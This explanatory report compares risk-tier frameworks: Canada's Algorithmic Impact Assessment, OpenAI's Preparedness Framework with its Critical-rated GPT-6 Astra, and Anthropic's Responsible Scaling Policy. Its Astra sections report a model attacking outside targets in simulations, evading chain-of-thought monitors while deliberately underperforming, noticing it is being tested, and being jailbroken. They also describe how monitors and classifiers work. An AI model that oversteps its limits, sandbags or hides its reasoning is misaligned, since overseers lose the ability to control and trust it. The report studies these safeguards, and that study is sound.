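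### A worked example

Suppose that a department builds a program to assess applications for a one-off grant to flood victims. It later decides to use the same program for a lifelong disability pension. A wrongly refused applicant would now lose much more, for longer, so the impact score rises from 28 to 36. The other answers stay the same. All the scores are invented, but the arithmetic follows the official method:

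| | Flood grant | Disability pension |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 8 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| Impact | 28 | 36 |
| Data | 35 | 35 |
| Raw impact score | 94 (55.6%) | 102 (60.4%) |
| Mitigation score | 63 of 77 (81.8%) | 63 of 77 (81.8%) |
| Score after the 15 per cent deduction | 79.9 (47.3%) | 86.7 (51.3%) |
| Level | II | III |

Without the deduction, the flood-grant program would be at Level III. Its safeguards bring it down to Level II, where it can refuse applicants without a person making the final decision. If the department had earned two fewer mitigation points, it would have needed an official to make every final decision.

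With the same safeguards, the pension program stays at Level III. But if the department left risk questions worth three points blank because it did not know the answers, the raw score would be 99 and the final score 49.8 per cent. The program would then be at Level II and could refuse someone a lifelong pension on its own.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and it does so only if the raw score is between about 26 and 29 per cent, 51 and 59 per cent, or 76 and 88 per cent. The top range is the widest because the deduction is a share of the raw score, so a riskier system gets more points off for the same precautions.

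### When a department must reassess a system

A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule it sets, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV.

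Using a system for a different service counts as a significant change, so the department in the example would need a new assessment before using its program for pensions. Better analytical abilities and a different group of clients also count. Security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that leaves a model's abilities about the same do not count. As under the EU Act, much depends on whether the department recognises a gradual change as significant.

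It is hard to tell whether systems have changed level. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that departments do return to old records. For example, the immigration department released an assessment of a project on visitor records in October 2022, and the record was modified in February 2025. But the date does not show whether the level changed or someone fixed a typo. An outsider would have to compare successive versions of each assessment, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

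Changes to the questionnaire complicate the comparison further, because a more thorough questionnaire can lower the level of a system that has not changed. Suppose a system scores 45 points out of 169, which is 27 per cent and puts it at Level II. If the secretariat added questions worth 15 points and the system scored nothing on them, its score would fall to 24 per cent, or Level I.

### What the published assessments show

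Departments were slow to publish. Researchers writing in The Conversation counted only 18 published assessments in 2024, five years after the Directive took effect.

That total looks small beside the 409 entries in the government's register of AI systems, first published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed those entries, which came from 42 federal bodies, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. Many of those probably make no decisions about anyone. The remaining 14 per cent would be about 57 systems, some of them still in development or older than the Directive. The gap is a reason to check whether departments have skipped assessments, but it does not show that they have, particularly as the total was counted before the register was published.

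One published assessment covers a machine-learning model that helps manage the workload in employment insurance. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It received no deduction but was at Level I even without one, so it needed no peer review and, under the rules at the time, no public notice.

Direct evidence that officials choose answers to reach a particular level is lacking, but they could easily do so. People can complete the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they like. This helps a team see early which design choices would raise the level, but it also lets them find out which answers would lower it. If departments often chose answers this way, final scores might cluster just below the boundaries between levels, and mitigation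 scores just above 80 per cent. There appears to be no up-to-date public count of scores or levels that would reveal such a pattern.

Despite their precise scores, the assessments can also miss harms that the questions were not designed to find. Das and colleagues compared applicants' discussions on Reddit with the official assessment of a program that sorts visa applications by risk. They found that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of long waits and uncertainty, which matter a great deal to applicants. People who post about their visas online may have had worse experiences than most, so the study cannot show how common these effects are.

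### Should safeguards lower the level?

The best argument for the deduction is that people are exposed to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a system with good safeguards needs less oversight. The deduction also rewards departments for taking precautions early, when changes are easier to make. The deduction is fairly small, and the 80 per cent requirement is demanding. OpenAI has also scored risk after mitigation, in its Preparedness Framework.

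But safeguards mostly make an error less likely or easier to notice, and seldom make it less harmful to the person affected. Consulting disability groups may improve the pension program, for example, but a wrongly refused applicant still loses the same income. The mitigation score also adds up very different measures, so a department can earn the deduction with strong privacy protection even if the main danger is an inaccurate decision.

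A second problem is that departments earn some of the points toward this deduction for things they have to do anyway. The questionnaire gives points for having a process for challenging decisions and for measures against biased data, but the Directive already requires recourse and bias testing at every level.

A lower level can also remove the checks that would show whether the safeguards work. A peer-review guide from the Government of Canada (2025) requires review only at Levels II to IV. If a department's claims about its safeguards move a system from Level II to Level I, no outside expert has to examine those claims. A move from Level III to Level II is worse for applicants because a person no longer has to make the final decision.

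Elsewhere in the scheme, the secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level. The European Commission takes the same approach to general-purpose models, so providers cannot move a model out of the systemic-risk tier by adding safeguards. The Canadian system should likewise use the raw score to set the level, and count safeguards towards meeting that level's duties. If the government wants to keep the deduction as an incentive, it could grant it only after independent reviewers have checked the safeguards in use, and still require a human to make the final decision for any system whose raw score is above 50 per cent.

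### Who can loosen the rules

The Treasury Board can change the levels and their duties, and Canada's chief information officer is responsible for the questionnaire. Changing the questionnaire's weights could move many systems to different levels at once without changing the Directive. Departments classify their own systems, and a central review board can grant exceptions to particular requirements. The secretariat oversees compliance, so the body that writes the rules also checks whether departments follow them. Canada has no outside authority like those that can overrule a provider's classification in the EU.

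The evidence for changes to the Directive comes mainly from consultation. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials consulted more than 30 groups for the third review, including universities, unions and human rights bodies. That is a good way to find gaps in the rules, but it provides little information about how often systems at each level make mistakes. The new records of complaints and overrides could be better evidence if departments published them by level.

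The government publishes its changes to the Directive, and it has tightened the rules more than once. The 2023 amendments, for example, added duties on bias testing and widened the Directive's scope. A few changes proposed in the fourth review would loosen the rules. One would end the duty to release the government's own source code, because no other federal software still had such a duty. That reason is about consistency and doesn't show that the risk is lower. Still, the rules have become stricter overall, so the Directive itself does not look like a case of normalised risk.

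Departments publish the raw, mitigation and final scores together, so readers can see when safeguards have lowered a system's level. But the questions, the weights and the department's answers can all change between versions, so readers cannot tell whether an individual system has moved to a lower level without becoming less risky. If the portal recalculated old assessments with the current questionnaire and showed the results side by side, it would be much easier to see which systems had become less risky and which had only received a lower score.

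## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: from a bar on release to release with safeguards

The EU's Code of Practice lets each AI developer choose its own capability thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical", the highest level, for hacking ability. The two ratings are on different scales, so comparing them does not show that OpenAI loosened its rule. "Medium" described the risk left after safeguards, whereas "Critical" describes what a model can do without them.

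### The 2023 version: scoring risk twice

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. It graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, the grades were roughly:

| Grade | What the model can do |
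|---|---|
| Low | Help attackers only with tasks other than programming, such as translation |
| Medium | Make skilled attackers much faster, for example by more than halving the time a key task takes |
| High | Develop valuable exploits against well-protected targets without help, or carry out such an attack from a detailed plan |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

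OpenAI planned to score each model twice. For the first score, its staff would test a version without safeguards, tuned to bring out the dangerous ability. For the second, they would run the same tests with the safeguards on. Three rules depended on these scores:

- If the first score was high or critical, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was medium or low.
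- It could develop a model further only if the second score was high or lower, apart from work to make the model safer.

The rules banned no ability outright. A model that scored critical without safeguards could still go on sale if safeguards brought its score down to medium, and OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted customers might be enough. Canada's questionnaire also lets safeguards lower a system's tier, but only by one level, while OpenAI set no limit on the reduction.

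If a model's first score was critical, OpenAI also needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Filters on customers' requests could not satisfy this condition because it concerned the model's own behaviour.

The second score could seriously understate the danger of a model. Suppose a model can write working exploits for 90 out of 100 flaws, but its safety training makes it refuse 88 of those 90 requests. It would score 2 out of 100 and look almost harmless, but an attacker who found a way around the refusals would get the other 88 exploits. OpenAI later called this method of testing "flawed" and dropped it.

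### The 2025 version: capability first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

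| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Risk, scored before and after safeguards | Capability, tested without safeguards |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or lower after safeguards | At High or Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of high or lower after safeguards | At Critical, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
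| How OpenAI checks the safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the protected model | Tests each safeguard separately |

Safeguards can therefore no longer lower a model's tier, only meet that tier's requirements. The European Commission treats general-purpose models in the same way. This is the better design, because a dangerous model keeps its label and its security requirements even when its filters work well. But the condition for release became vaguer, because OpenAI had defined "medium" but attached no number or level to "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, found the new structure more sensible in its review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It objected, however, that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

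The rewrite also reduced some of OpenAI's duties. In 2023 OpenAI had promised independent audits of its scores, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only where it judged this necessary and feasible. It replaced safety drills, which it had promised to hold at least once a year, with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. It had also promised new tests whenever a model's effective training compute more than doubled, but now required tests during development only if its forecasts justified them.

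OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with it through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning, because persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking. Those criteria require, among other things, that the harm be severe and either immediate or impossible to undo. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old critical level had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI's argument that society would need more than one company's filters to cope with such a model may well be right, but it is no reason to stop measuring the ability. OpenAI did not offer evidence that its models had turned out less persuasive than it feared.

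### What counts as Critical

Both definitions of Critical for cybersecurity have two parts, and a model needs to meet only one. The first part concerns "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw the software's maker does not know about. In both versions, the model must develop working exploits of all severity levels without human help. The difference is where it must be able to do this:

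- 2023: "across all software projects"
- 2025: "in many hardened real-world critical systems"

The later wording makes the critical threshold easier to reach, which makes the rule stricter. The 2023 wording required a model to break "all software", so a single program that it could not break would keep it below critical. The later wording requires only "many" hardened, or well-protected, systems. Breaking thousands of neglected hobby programs would not count, but this doesn't make the test harder to meet than before, because "all software" already included hardened systems. Any model that met the old wording would also meet the new one, and many models could meet only the new one.

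The second part did not change. A model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI raised some other thresholds. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could help anyone create a known biological or chemical weapon. The 2025 definition of Critical omits this ability, so a model with it alone would only be High. The threshold for AI research also rose. The old version gave the example of a model that independently found a way to make training twice as efficient. The new one requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. OpenAI had called its first thresholds speculative, so it was reasonable to revise them, but it did not publish test results that would justify each change.

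The consequences of reaching Critical also changed. In 2023 OpenAI committed to having enough safeguards ready by the time a model reached that level. In 2025 it added, for each danger, that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard. The safeguards listed at the end of the 2025 document are for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

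### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has really happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
3. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

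Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway, and lower its own requirement to 70 per cent, which would still be more protective than the rival's safeguards. If the rival then improved its safeguards to stop more than 70 per cent, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse, but the clause would not require OpenAI to return to 99 per cent.

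The clause is still more open than a silent change would be, because OpenAI must acknowledge using it. But rivals' models also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. This applies to ordinary releases, and OpenAI has no duty to disclose how much it affected the judgment. If the baseline rises with each competitor's release, the standard for "sufficient" can loosen without anyone using the clause.

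The same people make decisions under the framework and decide whether to change it. In both cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without its advice. The board can reverse a decision, but no one outside the company can.

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for this work and said it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

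### How Astra reached the top tier

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The later GPT-5.6 family was also High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, those models could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out a full attack on their own. Astra came next, and its classification and release took less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
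|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

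OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after reaching its preliminary conclusion. Tiers based on tests often let a developer keep working normally while it argues about the result. OpenAI avoided this weakness by acting before it was certain.

OpenAI based the final classification on several kinds of evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol,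 the strongest model in the previous family, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most important evidence came from laboratory trials against real software. Human experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

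Outside testers found Astra's ability more limited. Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes were serious. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra could not yet break into "many" hardened systems, but to its credit, it chose the stricter tier.

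Astra would not have met the first part of the 2023 definition, because it failed to break plenty of software. It may have met the second part, since it had broken into the browser when given little more than a goal. Its first score on the old scale would therefore have been at least high, and possibly critical.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in any development over safety. Axios'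 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the risk of cyberattacks.

It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the pause. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI gave the incident and Astra's test results as separate reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a way to strengthen the company's training systems after the incident. OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had been rated High.

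We can identify one effect of the new tier. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever its strongest models used tools in training or tests. On 7 August, because Astra might be Critical, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

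Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. If all development had to stop until a Critical standard existed, smaller runs should have stopped too. OpenAI could reply that it had specified new controls before it confirmed the rating, and that any continuing work had to meet them. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the instruction requires the company to specify safeguards but not to publish them.

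### The safeguards and how well they worked

OpenAI wanted to prevent criminals from using Astra to attack important systems, and to prevent Astra from doing something similar without being asked. OpenAI's main protection against criminals is training the model to refuse. When tested with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

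This is a large improvement, but the earlier models were bound to do badly because OpenAI's own attack programs had written the prompts to defeat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is still not enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts.

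OpenAI therefore also added separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and it puts stricter limits on accounts that look suspicious or bans them. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal rules, still found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI took steps to block them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

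Access to the strongest abilities depends on who the customer is. At first OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use them for advanced security work. A programme for vetted defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks that involved building a demonstration exploit when it had ordinary access, and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent. But the arrangement relies on OpenAI's vetting and on customers keeping their accounts secure.

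Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms from these protections could also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is more mixed. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked it in 55 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra did attack outside targets in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In these simulations, Astra was stuck on a hacking challenge and found that it seemed to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into a public software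 project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500.

None of these attacks involved a real system, and Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its environment might be fake. This makes the bad results less alarming and the good results weaker evidence of safety. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

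Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

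This is a problem for the tiers because OpenAI classifies models by testing what they can do. A model that failed on purpose without being noticed might end up in too low a tier. There is no sign that Astra did this, since it scored well enough to reach the top tier in cybersecurity. But its ratings below High for AI research and below Critical for biology depend on low scores, and OpenAI admitted that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

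### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI does not appear to have published the Critical standard that its framework called for. The closest thing is a statement in its 1 September announcement that safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible but include no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 80 per cent would have been enough, or how many of the UK institute's 499 runs would have had to go wrong before OpenAI delayed the release.

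The system card describes Astra's safeguards at length. It summarises an internal report that the Safety Advisory Group used when it recommended release. OpenAI withheld some details because they could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep secret how a filter works but a much weaker reason to withhold the performance level it had to reach.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August, after the preliminary finding, it promised a revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered the framework, largely written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI still used the April 2025 thresholds to classify Astra, which it released two weeks after promising the revision. It used the same framework on 22 September to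 rate two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High.

### Did the stopping point become a condition of release?

The case that OpenAI loosened its rules starts with the top tier in the framework's first version, the critical level, which Mowshowitz described as "do not train further". By September 2026 OpenAI was training further versions of a Critical model and selling the current one. It had replaced a defined score with its own judgement that the risk was small enough, and the people who made that judgement also had a commercial interest in the release. A written standard and an updated framework might have limited their discretion, but OpenAI published neither before Astra went on sale.

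The counterargument is that this comparison uses two different measurements. The 2023 limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and Astra might have passed them. With ordinary access it completed very few exploit tasks, so OpenAI's old method could easily have given it a score of medium or lower after safeguards. Daybreak Blue would have scored higher, but the 2023 version let OpenAI count restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. On this view, escalation worked as the framework's designers intended when a test result moved Astra to a stricter tier and OpenAI responded with more monitoring, tighter security and restricted access.

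The second account is more accurate about release. OpenAI never had a ban on releasing Critical models, so it did not abandon one. The 2023 rule might also have been easier to satisfy, since it relied on a test that refusals could distort.

The first account is stronger on the conditions for continuing development. If Astra had counted as critical under the old definition, OpenAI would have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks uninstructed. The attacks in the UK institute's simulations make that hard to claim, although it is debatable whether they were serious enough to count. The 2025 version requires safeguards against a misaligned model, but OpenAI can meet that requirement partly through monitoring. It can therefore continue with a model it does not fully trust, as long as it believes it can catch misbehaviour in time. This is riskier than it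 was in 2025 because Astra is harder to monitor.

On the public evidence, Astra's release does not meet the test for normalisation. OpenAI pointed to new safeguards and published many of the test results, including some unfavourable ones. It did not argue that the risk was familiar or that earlier models had caused no disaster, and neither of its September announcements relied on the clause about rivals. But the release cannot be called a justified revision either, because nobody outside the company knows what standard the test results had to meet.

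The lack of a published standard matters more for the next Critical model than it did for Astra. If OpenAI still has none by then, it will be natural to compare the new model's safeguards with Astra's, and a model that does slightly worse on one test may seem close enough. NASA's engineers made the same kind of comparison when they judged new damage to the shuttle's O-rings against the damage they had already accepted. If OpenAI published a pass mark before testing the next model, outsiders could see whether the company had kept to it.

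## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: safety levels and the dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI developer to publish a framework tying a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company committed to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe. In November it delayed training its next model, although the policy does not appear to have required this.

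### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. At biosafety level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, scientists study viruses such as Ebola, often in sealed suits with their own air supply. A laboratory may not handle a microbe until it has the precautions for that microbe's level.

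ASL-1 was for systems that could not cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic defines a capability threshold, such as being able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon.
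2. It tests its models regularly to see whether they are close to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place against misuse, theft or both.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic pauses until they are.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company hoped that the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and that rivals would copy it. It also expected the highest safety levels to be too demanding for one company to meet alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those levels were needed.

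The comparison with laboratories fails at the second step because a microbiologist usually knows which microbe is in the flask, while a developer has to build a model before finding out what it can do.

### Eight revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these main changes:

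| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or redefined |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for speeding up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed rules for testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
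| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports, a Roadmap of safety goals | No commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Outside trustees can demand external review | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Nothing major | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
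| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose that a report has redactions | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see the full reports |

With version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin, under which a model had to be about six times short of the threshold in scale. Anthropic then doubled the interval between tests, saying that rushed tests were worse, and removed the fixed margin, saying that nobody could calculate one with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that relaxes a rule soon after breaking it should show that the new rule would catch the same dangers. Anthropic offered only its own judgement that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

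The same version made another part of the policy stricter. Anthropic had relied on tests chosen in advance, but now it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model might be dangerous.

### Activating ASL-3 under doubt

Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not shown that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe when they argued for a delay the night before.

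The doubt remains. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is clearly low. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether a novice could do this, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

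Anthropic had published plans for the new safeguards in October 2024. The protections against misuse had four layers:

- Access controls: ordinary customers get the standard restrictions, while vetted users with a good reason can get some of them lifted.
- Classifiers: separate AI models scan each request and each answer as Claude writes it, and can block dangerous material.
- Slower monitoring: a cheap model looks through finished conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
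- Rapid response: when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers to stop it.

Anthropic planned to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, by requiring more than one person to authorise access and by letting only approved software run on employees' computers.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet in version 2.2 of the policy. ASL-3 already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded all other insiders working for a state, and sophisticated insiders acting alone. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This argument is about the risk itself,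 so it could justify the revision. The timing still invites suspicion, because Anthropic removed part of a requirement just before it first had to meet it, and did not say whether it could have met the original.

Even so, the activation is one of the clearest cases of a developer moving a model to a stricter tier before it had proof that the tier was needed. Anthropic later reported that it had introduced ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same for higher levels.

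### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The most detailed outside comparison is in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They found that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections, including ASL-3, but weakened its promises about future ones.

Version 3.0 of the policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable. It also gives requirements for only one safety level beyond a model's current abilities. Earlier versions gave them for two, though those for the higher level were vague. Anthropic had come to see long lists of controls for future models as too rigid.

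Version 3.0 instead lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The two lists differ most on security. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection against theft from 1 to 5, and level 4 is meant to stop most attacks by states. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to reach roughly that level as its models improved. It now recommends level 4 for the industry but promises only ambitious research projects to improve its own security.

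Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The next threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the second of these. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not meet the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

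Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and removed its references to cyberattacks, which had never had a formal threshold. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for them, although OpenAI put Astra in its top tier for hacking two months later.

In return, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals. One was to build an automated system that finds more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than outside hackers who are paid for each one they report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records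 that it met this goal in October 2026, three months early. Williams and Freund see it as a weakness that Anthropic both sets these goals and assesses its own work.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment to pause was that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

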